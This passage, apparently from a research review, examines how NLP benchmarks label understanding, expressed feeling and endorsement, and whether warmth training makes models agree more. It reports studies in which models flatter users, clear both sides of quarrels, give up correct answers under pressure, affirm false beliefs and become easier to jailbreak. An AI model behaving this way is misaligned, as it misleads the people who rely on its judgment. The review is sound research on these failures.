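CompanionBench comes closest to treating approval as a separate matter. Liu and colleagues object to benchmarks that mainly reward warmth, including ESConv. Their judges score each conversation from 1 to 10 on ten capabilities. They score validating emotions separately from recognising and understanding them, and give no points for warmth itself. They also deduct points for 18 kinds of bad behaviour, including "sycophantic validation", passing judgment on a third party in a relationship conflict, and colluding with a harmful intention. A reply such as "She had it coming" would count as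 passing judgment on a third party.

"You were right to tell your parents" is harder to classify. The benchmark's example of sycophantic validation is agreeing with someone who says "I'm worthless", which endorses a harsh self-judgment. Its positive capability for disagreeing, "calibrated challenge", also applies only when a user attacks their whole self and either the attack is plainly distorted or the user wants the system to endorse it. The writer of the sister message does not attack their whole self. A system that gently told the writer that the disclosure was unfair would therefore earn no credit for challenging, and whether a system lost points for approving would depend on how broadly the judge read "sycophantic".

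If the judge did deduct points for sycophantic validation, one instance would lower a conversation's final score by a third of the full range. But CompanionBench's main ranking uses the scores before deductions, so a developer who looked only at the leaderboard would miss the part of the benchmark that deals most directly with endorsement.

Two of the positive scales could reward approval. On the validation scale, which is partly based on Linehan's levels, a reply scores about 4 for accurately reflecting an emotion but about 8 for telling users that anyone would feel as they do, so a system scores higher by endorsing the feeling. On the "positive resonance" scale, a reply gets top marks for sharing enthusiastically in good news and low marks for dampening it. If the writer came back delighted that the parents were furious with the sister, an enthusiastic reply could score well on this scale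 unless the judge also applied a penalty.

Liu and colleagues tested 28 systems, each in 500 Chinese and 500 English conversations with a simulated user. Even the best systems were weakest at calibrated challenge and at helping users regulate their emotions. Scores for recognition, understanding and validation rose and fell almost together, while calibrated challenge and tolerating uncertainty added the most independent information. This suggests that whether a system will disagree is worth measuring separately from how well it understands. However, the judges were all language models, and the benchmark doesn't compare the systems with human counsellors.

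The next table sorts the resources by target. "None" means the resource has no label for that target, even if the target appears often in the conversations.

| Resource | Understanding | Expressed feeling | Endorsement |
|---|---|---|---|
| EmpatheticDialogues | None; labels the speaker's emotion | None | None |
| Welivita and Pu's intents | Acknowledging | Sympathizing, consoling | Agreeing, whatever the listener agreed with |
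| ESConv | Restatement, reflection of feelings | None of its own | Mixed into affirmation and reassurance |
| Motivational interviewing behaviours | Simple and complex reflections | Partly in support | Probably mixed into affirming and supporting |
| EPITOME | Interpretations, explorations | Emotional reactions | None |
| News essays | None | None; records the author's own reported feeling | None |
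| Condolence | Mixed into one rating | Mixed into one rating | Mixed into the same rating through responsibility |
| Pang and colleagues' corpus | Mixed into one validation label | None | Possible when a reply acknowledges an action |
| EmoTrace, with the PsyDT scales | Cognitive empathy | Emotional empathy | None |
| CompanionBench | Emotion recognition and understanding | Partly in positive resonance | Deductions for sycophancy, judging others and collusion |

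None of these resources labels whether the reply told the person that what they did was right. A recent scheme at least includes endorsement as a category, sorting model replies into Soothe, Reframe and Endorse.

### The 2022 critique

Researchers had noticed that they were measuring different things under the name "empathy". Lahnala, Welch and colleagues (2022), in *A Critical Reflection and Forward Perspective on Empathy and Natural Language Processing*, examined how 48 papers defined and evaluated empathy. Eight gave no definition that a reader could infer, ten only implied one through the task, and ten gave a vague one or confused empathy with something else, such as sympathy. Only 17 gave a description grounded in theory.

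The evaluations were even narrower. Nineteen papers used a single label or rating that covered only emotional empathy, and another eight used a single one without specifying what it covered. Only eight rated cognitive and emotional empathy separately. Papers that carefully defined empathy as having several parts often asked raters only about emotion.

Lahnala and colleagues' review found that most work loosely defined empathy as understanding someone's feelings and responding appropriately. Many researchers took "appropriately" to mean matching the user's emotion, or at least answering a negative message in a negative tone. When a user is angry at their sister, a matching reply blames her, so a developer who aims only for emotional matching can end up training a system to take sides. The review also cites a 2021 study by Xie and Pu in which empathetic listeners often responded to sadness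 and anger with questions instead of simply matching the emotion.

In their review, Lahnala and colleagues mainly recommended paying more attention to cognitive empathy. One suggestion was to test empathic accuracy, which is how closely an observer's guesses about someone's thoughts and feelings match that person's own account. Such a test would be hard to pass by flattery, because the guesses have to match that account. Psychologists have methods for measuring empathic accuracy, but Lahnala and colleagues knew of no one who had used them in natural language processing.

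The review mainly covers papers from the ACL Anthology and stops in 2022, before most people had used a chatbot built on a large language model. Some later researchers do score understanding separately, as in CompanionBench and the PsyDT scales. But even if all researchers fully followed the recommendation, their datasets and benchmarks could still leave approval unlabelled. EPITOME, for example, scores cognitive and affective empathy but does not label approval.

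### Whether the definitions matter in practice

Lahnala and colleagues (2025) tested whether vague definitions of empathy matter in practice by checking how well a model trained on one empathy task could learn another. If all the datasets measured the same thing, training on one should help with the rest.

One study took 18 tasks from nine English datasets, including EmpatheticDialogues, EPITOME, Condolence and the news essays. Two of the researchers first rated each task from 1 to 5 on how detailed its definition of empathy was, how closely its labels matched that definition (the "link"), and how likely the situation was to evoke empathy. Condolence scored 5 for definition but only 2 for link, because it combines six appraisals into one number. All three EPITOME scales scored 3 on both. Emotion prediction in EmpatheticDialogues scored 2 for definition and 1 for link.

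They also sorted the tasks into three groups of six. Direct tasks label the components of empathy that the dataset defines, as Welivita and Pu's intents do. Abstract tasks, including Condolence and EPITOME, use a coarser version of the definition. Adjacent tasks label something related to empathy, such as the speaker's emotion.

The researchers used RoBERTa-base, a small language model from 2019 that developers adapt to classify text. They trained it on one task and then on a second, and compared its results on the second with those of a model trained only on the second. They did this for all 306 ordered pairs of the 18 tasks.

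Practice on one task rarely produced a statistically significant gain on another, and significant losses were much more common. Direct tasks were the most useful to practise on and did the least damage. No abstract task improved significantly after practice on anything else. For example, every other task made the model somewhat worse at EPITOME's interpretations, including practice on EPITOME's own emotional reactions, which lowered its score from 0.63 to 0.56 out of 1. Practice on the emotions in news essays did less harm (0.61), so these losses don't show that feeling and understanding are different skills.

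Lahnala and colleagues fitted a statistical model that predicted the gain or loss for each pair from the characteristics of the two tasks. They shuffled one characteristic at a time and measured how much worse the predictions became. The share of variation the model explained fell by 0.40 when they shuffled the definition ratings, 0.29 for the link ratings, 0.23 for the source of the data and 0.18 for the type of text. Similarity between the texts of the two datasets, which had predicted such results in earlier research on other tasks, made almost no difference.

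This is reasonable evidence that the datasets aren't interchangeable, but weaker evidence about why. The ratings came from two people who also ran the study. They agreed closely on definition and link (0.86 and 0.83, where 1 is perfect) but much less on how likely a situation was to bring out empathy (0.46). Scores for a few pairs also dropped sharply, which looks more like failed training than conflicting concepts. For example, after training on EPITOME's explorations, the score for recognising emotions in EmpatheticDialogues fell from 0.39 to 0.04. Because the statistical model predicted percentage changes, a few such cases could have heavily influenced its results.

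RoBERTa-base is also far smaller than the models behind current dialogue systems. A large model whose training data already includes many arguments between siblings might transfer more easily between these tasks. The study used RoBERTa-base only to classify text and did not test what any model generates after training on the tasks. Lahnala and colleagues acknowledge that there is still no compelling evidence that the better-defined tasks have a practical benefit.

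The ratings also don't measure whether a definition counts agreement as empathy, which matters to a developer worried about approval. They measure how detailed the definition is and how faithfully the labels follow it. Welivita and Pu's intents, which include "agreeing", averaged 4.5 for definition and a perfect 5 for the link between definition and labels.

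## Whether the three come apart in model replies, and who can tell

Measuring how often comfort and approval occur in the same reply requires a label for each. In *What Users Cannot See*, Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026) scored the two separately in nearly 9,000 replies by GPT-5.6 Luna, a 2026 OpenAI model. They sampled 2,991 posts from four Reddit forums, two for venting and two for advice. The model answered each post three times: without special instructions, as the writer's close friend and as the writer's licensed therapist. Because the posts were the same each time, average differences among the three sets of replies come from the instructions.

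Two judge models, Qwen3.8-Max and Claude Sonnet 5, rated every reply for nine behaviours. Each judge marked whether the reply contained each behaviour and, if so, scored its strength from 1 to 4. Chi and colleagues averaged the two judges' scores for the 8,930 replies that both had rated successfully.

### Soothe, Reframe and Endorse

Chi and colleagues then ran a factor analysis, which groups measurements that tend to rise and fall together. If replies that score high on one behaviour usually score high on two others, the analysis represents all three by a single factor. They named the three resulting factors Soothe, Reframe and Endorse. In the table, the loading shows how closely a behaviour follows its factor, from 0 for no connection to about 1 for a very close one. The example sentences apply the study's rubric to the sister message.

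| Factor | Behaviour | A sentence that would count | Loading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soothe | Regulatory containment | "You don't have to sort this out tonight." | 0.84 |
| Soothe | Emotional validation | "It makes sense that you're hurt." | 0.76 |
| Soothe | Esteem support | "You matter, whatever happens with her." | 0.74 |
| Reframe | Psychoeducation | "After years of feeling overlooked, people feel small slights more sharply." | 0.89 |
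| Reframe | Cognitive reappraisal | "She may have had an awful week and lost track of the date." | 0.77 |
| Reframe | Moral discordance | "A forgotten birthday isn't really something to hold against her." | 0.49 |
| Endorse | Appraisal endorsement | "She clearly doesn't care about you." | 0.82 |
| Endorse | Moral concordance | "It was unfair of her to forget you." | 0.82 |
| Endorse | Emotional amplification | "I'm furious with her just reading this." | 0.60 |

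Endorse and Soothe had a correlation of 0.04, which means they shared about 0.2% of their variation. Knowing how much a reply soothes therefore barely helps predict how much it endorses. The method did not force this result, because it allows factors to correlate.

Endorse and Reframe were almost uncorrelated (−0.10), sharing about 1% of their variation. A reply can do both, as in "It was unfair of her to forget, though she may have had an awful week." Soothe and Reframe were more strongly correlated, at 0.31.

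Comfort and endorsement can often occur together even when the correlation between them is near zero. Each soothing behaviour appeared in 80 to 93% of replies, and each endorsing one in 19 to 40%. Most replies that endorsed the writer's view must therefore have soothed as well, but they weren't noticeably more soothing than replies that didn't endorse it.

Soothing was so common that there were few cold replies to compare, which also makes a link between comfort and endorsement harder to detect. The overall figure for Soothe combines two small, opposite associations. Emotional validation loaded at 0.21 on Endorse and regulatory containment at −0.21, so replies that strongly validated feelings tended to endorse slightly more, and calming replies slightly less.

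### Friend and therapist

The three sets of instructions provide better evidence than the correlations because the researchers controlled the instructions. The next table shows how many standard deviations each persona moved the scores from those of the replies without instructions.

| Persona | Soothe | Reframe | Endorse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friend | +0.35 | −0.08 | +0.21 |
| Therapist | +0.48 | +0.22 | −0.10 |

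Both personas made the replies more soothing, but the friend persona agreed more with the writer and the therapist persona agreed less. Counsellors claim they can comfort people without taking their side, and the therapist replies suggest that a model can imitate this when told to. The friend replies fit Thornton's idea that models produce an average of human consolation.

The differences between friend and therapist replies were modest. Friend replies were 13 percentage points more likely to present the writer's guesses about other people's motives or the future as fact, and 7 points more likely to agree with the writer about who was to blame, but they were not reliably more likely to intensify the emotion. A developer who searched for angry or dramatic language would miss most of the extra agreement because its tone was measured. When Chi and colleagues adjusted for reply length, the gap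 in endorsement between friend and therapist replies grew from about 0.31 to 0.43 standard deviations.

Comfort and endorsement rose together in one comparison. Replies to people who were venting scored 0.58 standard deviations higher on Soothe and 0.31 higher on Endorse than replies to people who asked for advice. Adjusting for post length, negative emotion, conflict and topic reduced the difference in endorsement to 0.23. The gap between friend and therapist was also wider for venting. The sister message asks no question, so it would probably count as venting.

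Chi and colleagues also found that the friend persona raised endorsement and the therapist persona lowered it in replies by an earlier model, GPT-5.3. They scored those replies with an older rubric that combined soothing with reappraisal, so this check supports the Endorse result better than the results for the other two factors.

### Where the factors differ from the three targets

None of the factors represents understanding. The rubric gives its highest score for emotional validation to replies that identify feelings the writer has not named, so a perceptive guess raises the Soothe score. But the judges could check the guess only against the post, and nobody asked the writer whether it was right. A reply that confidently attributed the hurt in the sister message to a fear of abandonment could get the highest validation score even if it was wrong.

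Soothe and Endorse each cover part of the feeling a reply expresses. A brief sympathetic phrase gets a low score for emotional validation, which belongs to Soothe, while first-person shock, anger or disgust counts as emotional amplification, which belongs to Endorse. This grouping is reasonable for anger at the sister, which implies blame. But because of it, the correlation of 0.04 can't show whether replies that express more feeling also endorse more.

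Approval of the writer's action can count towards any of the factors. Esteem support includes praising a person's choice, so "It took courage to tell your parents" would raise the Soothe score. If the writer had added "I feel like a terrible person," the reply "You did nothing wrong by telling them" would contradict that self-blame. This is moral discordance in the rubric, and it counts towards Reframe. A reply agreeing that the writer was terrible would raise the Endorse score. Endorse therefore measures agreement with the writer's own reading of events, however harsh, and only partly covers approval of what the writer did.

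The scoring rubric may also have lowered the correlation between emotional validation and endorsement, because it required judges to rate validation on feelings alone and disregard who was right. That instruction alone would not make the friend and therapist personas move endorsement in opposite directions. The judges also did not assess whether the agreement was deserved, so a high Endorse score is not evidence of sycophancy.

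### When both sides ask

One way to test for sycophancy is to have a model answer both people in a quarrel. Cheng and her collaborators do this in their ELEPHANT benchmark. They define social sycophancy as excessive protection of a user's "face", the image people want others to have of them.

The first version, *Social Sycophancy* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025), measured emotional validation and moral endorsement separately, though it did not yet include paired quarrels. It found that eight models offered emotional validation in 76% of their replies to general advice questions, compared with 22% of human replies. It also used posts from r/AmITheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and others vote on who was wrong. When the forum had blamed the poster, the models still affirmed the poster's behaviour in 42% of cases. The validation and endorsement figures come from different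 posts, so they don't show whether models that validate more also endorse more.

*ELEPHANT* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven models and reported a similar gap for validation, 72% against 22%. It also included 1,591 quarrels told from both sides. In each, one account came from a person the forum had cleared, and GPT-4o rewrote it from the viewpoint of the person at fault. On average, the models told both sides they had done nothing wrong in 48% of the quarrels. The table gives the share of quarrels in which a model treated both sides favourably.

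| Model | Cleared both sides | Validated both sides | Accepted both framings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 15% | 44% | 59% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 15% | 52% | 46% |
| GPT-5 | 22% | 47% | 81% |
| GPT-4o | 40% | 69% | 74% |
| Mistral 7B | 49% | 72% | 92% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 56% | 64% | 83% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 62% | 81% | 92% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 65% | 56% | 70% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 67% | 57% | 80% |
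| Mistral Small 24B | 67% | 51% | 84% |
| Llama 3 8B | 68% | 64% | 80% |

Claude, Gemini and GPT-5 validated both sides at least twice as often as they cleared both. The last four models cleared both sides more often than they validated both. Validation and endorsement can therefore each occur without the other. Across all eleven models, however, the two rates correlate at about 0.48 (calculated from the table), so models that validated both sides more often also tended to clear both more often. Eleven models are too few for a precise estimate.

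The verdicts came from prompts that allowed only a one-word answer, whereas the other two columns describe full replies. A model that has to choose a verdict may blame someone whom its ordinary reply would have reassured. GPT-5, for example, rarely cleared both sides in its verdicts, but its full replies left both people's assumptions unchallenged in 81% of the quarrels. A reply that accepted without question that the sister forgot out of indifference would endorse part of the writer's account, even without saying "you were right".

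### Warm replies with different conclusions

Cheng and colleagues count emotional validation as a kind of sycophancy, although they say whether it is appropriate depends on context. Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues (2026), in *FIGS*, object that this penalizes ordinary kindness. To test this, they had a model write two replies to each of 50 posts, with the same sympathetic opening and the same reasoning. One reply reached a conclusion that the evidence supported, and the other simply agreed with the user.

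ELEPHANT's validation scorer flagged all 50 replies with the supported conclusion and 96% of those that simply agreed. Its framing scorer did better, flagging 10% of the first group and 88% of the second. A judge model using Pulipaka and colleagues' own sycophancy scale flagged none of the first group and 96% of the second. In their published example, the agreeing reply is easy to spot because it also calls the user "an incredible parent". A reply that added only "You were right to tell them" would be harder to spot.

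Their benchmark scores sycophancy separately from "calibrated validation", which requires a reply to acknowledge what the user shared, represent it accurately and leave decisions to the user. The second scale therefore covers part of understanding, but neither scale scores expressed feeling separately. A simulated user talks to each model for five exchanges and often presses for agreement.

Without special instructions, eight models from 2026 failed on sycophancy in 26 to 64% of the conversations that tested for it. Seven of them failed on validation in at most 5.5% of the conversations that tested for it. The eighth, Grok 4.6, had the lowest failure rate on sycophancy (26.2%) but the highest on validation (26.4%).

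When Pulipaka and colleagues instructed the models to put accuracy first, all eight became less sycophantic but worse at validation. For GPT-6 Astra, sycophancy failures fell from 27.4% to 3.1%, while validation failures rose from 0.9% to 15.5%. Four models were also given a prompt that asked for both firmness and proportionate warmth. Their sycophancy fell by about half or more, with at most two validation failures in 110 conversations. The researchers tuned this prompt to their own rubric, so it may work less well elsewhere, but the results show that these models can acknowledge a user's feelings while agreeing less.

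A study of first replies can also miss many failures. In the benchmark, the judge placed 94% of the sycophancy failures it cited after the first reply, and the most common failure was abandoning a supported position because the user insisted. Chi and colleagues studied only first replies. A model might answer the sister message without approving of the disclosure, then approve of it when the writer asks, "So you're taking her side?"

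*Lost in Delusion* (2026) examines a more dangerous form of agreement by comparing conversations with delusional users to matched conversations with users who are only distressed. Runs of emotional validation correlated with less safety intervention by the model, about equally in both settings (roughly −0.33). Only acceptance of the user's premises was related to safety intervention differently in the two settings. The paper concludes that sustained acceptance of premises, not validation or tone, turns ordinary empathy into collusion. However, the negative correlation is a reason not to assume that validation alone is harmless.

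### The usual form of an empathic reply

Models validate feelings so often partly because they tend to write the same kind of reply. In *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses*, Gueorguieva, Zhan and colleagues (2026) divided replies into ten tactics: emotional expression, empowerment, validation, information, paraphrasing, reappraisal, self-disclosure, advice, assistance and questioning. In their first study, human raters marked these tactics in 303 replies by three models and 290 replies by people with a background in psychology. In the second, a language model marked them in 2,962 replies by three newer models and 1,000 popular Reddit comments. The table gives the range across models for the four most common tactics.

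| Tactic | Model replies, first study | Model replies, second study |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrasing | 97–100% | 95–100% |
| Validation | 90–96% | 89–96% |
| Advice | 89–99% | 55–81% |
| Information | 88–94% for GPT-4 Turbo and Qwen2.5 | 20–58% |

In the first study, the models asked questions in only 1 to 11% of replies, offered assistance in 0 to 11%, and never disclosed a similar experience. The people also paraphrased in 91% of their replies and gave advice in 89%, but they included a personal experience in 17%. In the second study, 68% of the Reddit comments included a personal experience.

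The models also used the tactics in a similar order. A typical reply may open with an expression of feeling, such as "I'm so sorry to hear that." It then paraphrases and validates before giving advice and information, often with further reassurance in between. This template matched 83 to 90% of model replies in the first study but only 40% of the human ones. Gueorguieva and colleagues had developed it on those same replies, so the second study is a fairer test. In that study, the template matched 60 to 83% of model replies and 6% of the Reddit comments.

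Paraphrasing is weaker evidence of understanding than it might seem, because a model can repeat that the sister forgot the birthday and has stopped speaking to the writer without working out why the birthday mattered. Similarly, if a model validates feelings in more than nine out of ten replies, a user can't infer much about its view of the quarrel from having their own feelings validated.

None of the ten tactics is defined as approving of what someone did. An annotator might label "You were right to tell your parents" as validation or empowerment, but neither definition clearly covers it. Some of the examples come close to endorsement. "You're not overreacting" counts as validation although it judges that the feeling fits the events, and "that was out of your control" counts as reappraisal although it relieves the person of blame. A reply to the sister message could follow the template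 exactly with or without approving of the disclosure.

### How well experts agree

Two clinically trained raters agreed less on endorsement than on either of the other two factors. The raters, from a university counselling programme, independently scored 60 of the replies in the study by Chi and colleagues. In the table, 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

| Raters compared | Soothe | Reframe | Endorse |
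|---|---|---|---|
| The two experts | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.40 |
| The two judge models | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| The experts' average and Qwen3.8-Max | 0.67 | 0.71 | 0.63 |
| The experts' average and Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.72 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| The lay raters' average and the experts' average | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.41 |

The experts' 0.40 for Endorse is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.04 to 0.64. On Endorse, though not on Soothe, both judge models agreed better with the experts' average than the experts agreed with each other. Chi and colleagues point out that this doesn't show the models are better raters, because averaging removes some of each expert's individual variation. The judge models may also share blind spots, so their close agreement with each other is only limited reassurance.

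*Auditing Support Strategies in LLMs through Grounded Multi-Turn Social Simulation* (2026) comes close to labelling understanding, expressed feeling and endorsement together. Its codebook has separate labels for sympathy (expressing sorrow or regret), empathy (which includes showing an understanding of the person's feelings), validation, and relief of blame. While developing the codebook, coders reached an agreement of 0.78 on sympathy, 0.66 on empathy, 0.61 on validation and 0.49 on relief of blame. Relief of blame is probably the closest of these to endorsement, although it would cover "It wasn't your fault" better than "She had it coming."

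Endorsement may sometimes be no harder to judge than comfort. Human raters of the conversations in *FIGS* agreed about equally on sycophancy (0.60) and validation (0.61). Judging sycophancy under the benchmark's rubric means deciding whether deleting the sentence that most favours the user would change the reply's message. That may be easier than deciding how strongly a reply agrees.

### What ordinary readers notice

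Chi and colleagues also recruited 94 American adults through Prolific, an online platform for research participants. Each person read one post and its three replies, rated them on a simplified version of the nine behaviours, and judged how helpful and desirable they were. The reliability of a single person's rating was 0.29 for Soothe, 0.27 for Reframe and 0.08 for Endorse, so one reader's Endorse rating barely predicts another's.

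Lay raters did better as a group, with a majority noticing 18 (60%) of the 30 instances of endorsing behaviour that the experts had agreed on. One reply could contain up to three such behaviours, so these instances don't represent 30 separate replies. A majority also noticed 86% of the soothing behaviours and 67% of the reframing ones. With only 30 instances, the true rate for endorsement could be anywhere from 42% to 75%, so it isn't clearly lower than the rate for reframing.

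The lay raters made different mistakes about comfort than about endorsement. When both experts agreed that a behaviour was absent, lay majorities wrongly reported it 41% of the time for soothing behaviours but only 14% of the time for endorsing ones. They therefore tended to see comfort that the experts didn't see and to miss endorsement that the experts did see. The raters also had a list of behaviours to look for, which ordinary users don't have.

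Ordinary readers may also link comfort and agreement more closely than the judge models did. In *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), participants read conversations and rated the chatbot. The resulting scale measures uncritical agreement, obsequiousness and excitement, and its scores were consistently related to ratings of empathy. This doesn't necessarily conflict with Chi and colleagues' correlation of 0.04, because their judges scored narrowly defined behaviours. The participants instead gave their impressions of a chatbot, and agreement may be part of what makes a chatbot seem empathic.

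*Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026) takes the user's perspective further by treating sycophancy as a degree of validation on a single scale. On that scale, "I can see why you're hurt" and "You were right to tell them" could differ only in how strongly they validate. If Chi and colleagues are right, a single scale describes the content of replies poorly, though it may still describe fairly well how users experience them.

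The personas received similar helpfulness ratings. On a scale from 0 to 4, the friend replies averaged 2.87, the therapist replies 2.78 and the replies without instructions 2.73. The difference between friend and therapist was small enough to count as equivalent under the half-point margin the researchers had set in advance. Desirability ratings did not differ reliably either. Yet participants identified the persona 48% of the time, compared with 33% expected from guessing, mostly because they recognised the therapist.

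People may still care about endorsement even though they rated the personas almost equally. The friend replies endorsed only somewhat more than the therapist replies and also reframed less, so a preference for endorsement could have been too small to detect or offset by something else. Comparing endorsing and non-endorsing replies to the same post would be a better test. Even so, a developer could not have told from these helpfulness ratings which persona agreed with people most, and a model trained on such ratings might not learn to distinguish endorsing replies from non-endorsing ones.

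## Whether training for warmth produces agreement

A developer who wants a kinder system usually trains an existing model further. This may be supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates example replies, or preference training, in which it moves towards replies that people or a judge model score higher. If the examples or scores mix comfort with approval, the system could learn to agree automatically, though its developer only wanted it to be kind. The likelihood of this depends on how approval gets into the training.

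### How approval can enter

Imitation is the simplest way that training for warmth can produce agreement. Suppose a developer collects replies from kind friends, and 30 in every 100 tell the person that they were right. A model that imitates these replies well will do so about as often, but it may approve in the wrong cases. If the friends mostly approved of people who deserved it, the model could learn to recognise those cases, or it could learn only that kind replies agree. In the second case, it would tell the writer of the sister message that the disclosure was fine.

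Endorsement can also rise along with comfort. A developer might have the model write several replies to each message, score them only for comfort and train the model towards the highest-scoring ones. These scores don't record endorsement, and neither does EPITOME. Endorsement will rise only if the more comforting replies to a message also tend to express more of it.

Raters may also reward approval itself. Someone choosing the more empathic of two replies may pick "You had every right to tell them" because it is nicer to read, or because they think a good friend takes your side. Training on such ratings raises endorsement even if comforting replies are no more likely than others to endorse.

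### Picking the most comforting of 16 replies

How much endorsement rises depends on what the raters reward. Suppose a system writes 16 replies to the sister message and the developer keeps the one that scores highest for comfort. If comfort scores are normally distributed, that reply will on average score about 1.77 standard deviations above the mean comfort score for replies to that message. Its endorsement score will on average exceed the mean by 1.77 standard deviations times the correlation between comfort and endorsement. The increase is 0.07 standard deviations at a correlation of 0.04, which Chi and colleagues found between their Soothe and Endorse factors, and 0.88 at a correlation of 0.5.

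Now suppose comfort and endorsement are unrelated, but raters score each reply as its comfort plus half its endorsement. These scores have a standard deviation of √(1² + 0.5²), or about 1.12, so endorsement has a correlation of 0.5 / 1.12, or about 0.45, with the score. Keeping the top-scoring reply raises endorsement by 1.77 × 0.45, or about 0.79.

| What the raters reward | Correlation between comfort and endorsement | Rise in comfort | Rise in endorsement |
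|---|---|---|---|
| Comfort only | 0.04 | 1.77 | 0.07 |
| Comfort only | 0.5 | 1.77 | 0.88 |
| Comfort, plus endorsement at half weight | 0 | 1.58 | 0.79 |
| Comfort, plus endorsement at a tenth of the weight | 0 | 1.76 | 0.18 |

When raters give endorsement half the weight of comfort, comfort still rises by 1.58 standard deviations, so a developer who tracked only comfort would see an improvement and miss the rise in endorsement. Endorsement rises by 0.79 standard deviations, and a reply that far above the mean is more endorsing than about 79% of the replies the system would otherwise write. Even raters who give endorsement a tenth of the weight of comfort raise it more than twice as much as selection for comfort alone does at a correlation of 0.04. A low correlation therefore limits the rise in endorsement only when raters judge comfort alone.

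The example assumes normally distributed scores and a straight-line relation between comfort and endorsement. Real endorsement scores are less evenly spread, since many replies contain no endorsement. The example also assumes that the correlation holds among replies to one message, whereas Chi and colleagues measured theirs across replies to many posts. If grieving people receive very comforting replies with little endorsement, and people in quarrels receive less comfort and more endorsement, the correlation across all replies could be close to zero even if the more comforting replies within each group are also the more endorsing ones.

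Training also differs from picking one reply because a developer can repeat the selection many times. Each round starts from a model that has already shifted, so small effects can accumulate. Noisy ratings counteract this by weakening the selection.

### Training models to sound warm

In the best-known experiment on warmth and agreement, from the Oxford Internet Institute, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher trained five models to sound warmer and then asked them questions with checkable answers (*Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, 2025). According to the University of Oxford's *Friendly AI chatbots make more mistakes and tell people what they want* (2026), *Nature* has since published the study under a more cautious title, in which warmth "can" reduce accuracy. The figures below are from the 2025 preprint.

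Ibrahim and colleagues took 1,617 conversations between people and ChatGPT, most of them about ordinary matters such as facts, code and creative writing. They had GPT-4o rewrite the 3,667 replies in a warmer style while keeping the facts and meaning. Then they fine-tuned Llama 8B, Mistral Small, Qwen 32B, Llama 70B and GPT-4o on the rewritten replies. They confirmed that the models had become warmer with a score that compares how likely a text is after phrases such as "My friend said" with how likely it is after "The stranger said".

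The original models gave wrong answers to between 4% and 35% of the questions, depending on the test. The warm models had higher error rates on all four tests, by 8.6 percentage points on medical questions, 8.4 on common misconceptions, 5.2 on conspiracy theories and disinformation, and 4.9 on trivia. The Oxford Internet Institute's *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (2026) gives the example of a user asking whether coughing can prevent a heart attack. Most models call this a hoax, but a warm one might call coughing "an interesting response". The preprint's abstract puts the increase in errors at 10 to 30 points, more than the average increase for plain questions on any of the four tests.

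Ibrahim and colleagues also added sentences to the questions. Some expressed an emotion, some expressed closeness or deference to the model, and some stated a wrong answer, as in "What is the capital of France? I think the answer is London."

| What the user added to the question | Extra errors by warm models, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 6.8 |
| Admiration or deference | 5.2 |
| Sadness | 11.9 |
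| A false belief | 11 |
| A false belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

Anger and happiness did not significantly change the gap, so sadness seems to matter more than emotion in general. This is worrying for systems that comfort people, because their users are often sad when they write.

Not all of these errors come from agreeing with the user. For example, a warm model may give a sad user the wrong capital when the user has suggested no answer. The 11-point gap for false beliefs also includes errors that warm models make anyway. The gap was already 6.8 points when users stated no belief, so only about four points seem to come from the belief itself. In one published reply, the warm Mistral model expressed agreement although the user had given it nothing to agree with. Asked who resigned as leader of the Scottish National Party in July 2000, it replied "You're absolutely right, and I appreciate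 you pointing that out" before naming the wrong man.

Ibrahim and colleagues checked several other explanations. The warm models did about as well as the originals on general knowledge and mathematics, except that the smallest scored lower on knowledge. They also refused harmful requests about as often. Their replies were shorter, but a gap of 7 points remained after adjusting for length. The most useful check was to fine-tune two of the models on the same conversations with the replies rewritten in a cold style. The change in their error rates ranged from a 3-point rise to a 13-point fall, so training on these conversations did not necessarily make a model unreliable.

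Using a system prompt to make Qwen and Llama warmer, without retraining them, also increased errors, though less consistently. When the questions included false beliefs, errors rose by up to 14 points for Qwen and 12 for Llama.

### What the rewriting prompt asked for

Ibrahim and colleagues' instructions for warmth combined several targets. GPT-4o had to express empathy specific to the user's situation, which calls for some understanding, and to use caring language, which expresses feeling. It also had to validate the user's feelings, offer reassurance, say "we", and write as the user's "closest and most supportive friend". Any of these instructions might have led a model trained on GPT-4o's output to learn to agree, and the experiment can't show which.

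The friend's voice may well explain the agreement, since Chi and colleagues' friend persona raised endorsement while their therapist persona lowered it. Training models on the same conversations rewritten in a therapist's voice would show whether they can become warmer without becoming more agreeable.

But the prompt did not ask for agreement, and it told GPT-4o to keep the content unchanged. If GPT-4o did this, the models had no extra agreement to imitate. They may instead have learned much earlier, from human writing or human ratings, that warm speakers avoid contradicting people, and fine-tuning may have brought out this habit. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest both sources. If so, removing approving sentences from the training examples might not stop a warm model from agreeing. But the researchers compared only 50 of the warm rewrites with the originals, so they could have missed small additions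 such as "you're so right to ask".

Cheung and Yang (2026) study a different harm of warmth training in *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning*. They report that it makes models easier to jailbreak, meaning to talk out of their safeguards, whereas Ibrahim and colleagues found no loss of refusals. To test whether empathy itself was the cause, they built conversations in which a disagreeable user gets a warm, calming reply. In most chat data, warmth probably goes with doing what the user wants, so a model can easily learn the two together. Examples of kind replies to difficult users could weaken that link.

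### Fine-tuning without added warmth

The cold models show that the style of the replies matters, but they don't show what happens to a model trained on the original replies. Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*. They collected 15,870 conversations from the same source, nearly ten times as many as Ibrahim and colleagues, and trained three small models on either the original replies or replies rewritten with the Oxford group's warmth prompt. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on three factual tests.

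| Test | Model | Before training | After original replies | After warm replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common misconceptions | Llama 3.1 8B | 74 | 65 | 65 |
| | Qwen3 8B | 82 | 73 | 76 |
| | DeepSeek-R1 8B | 73 | 70 | 71 |
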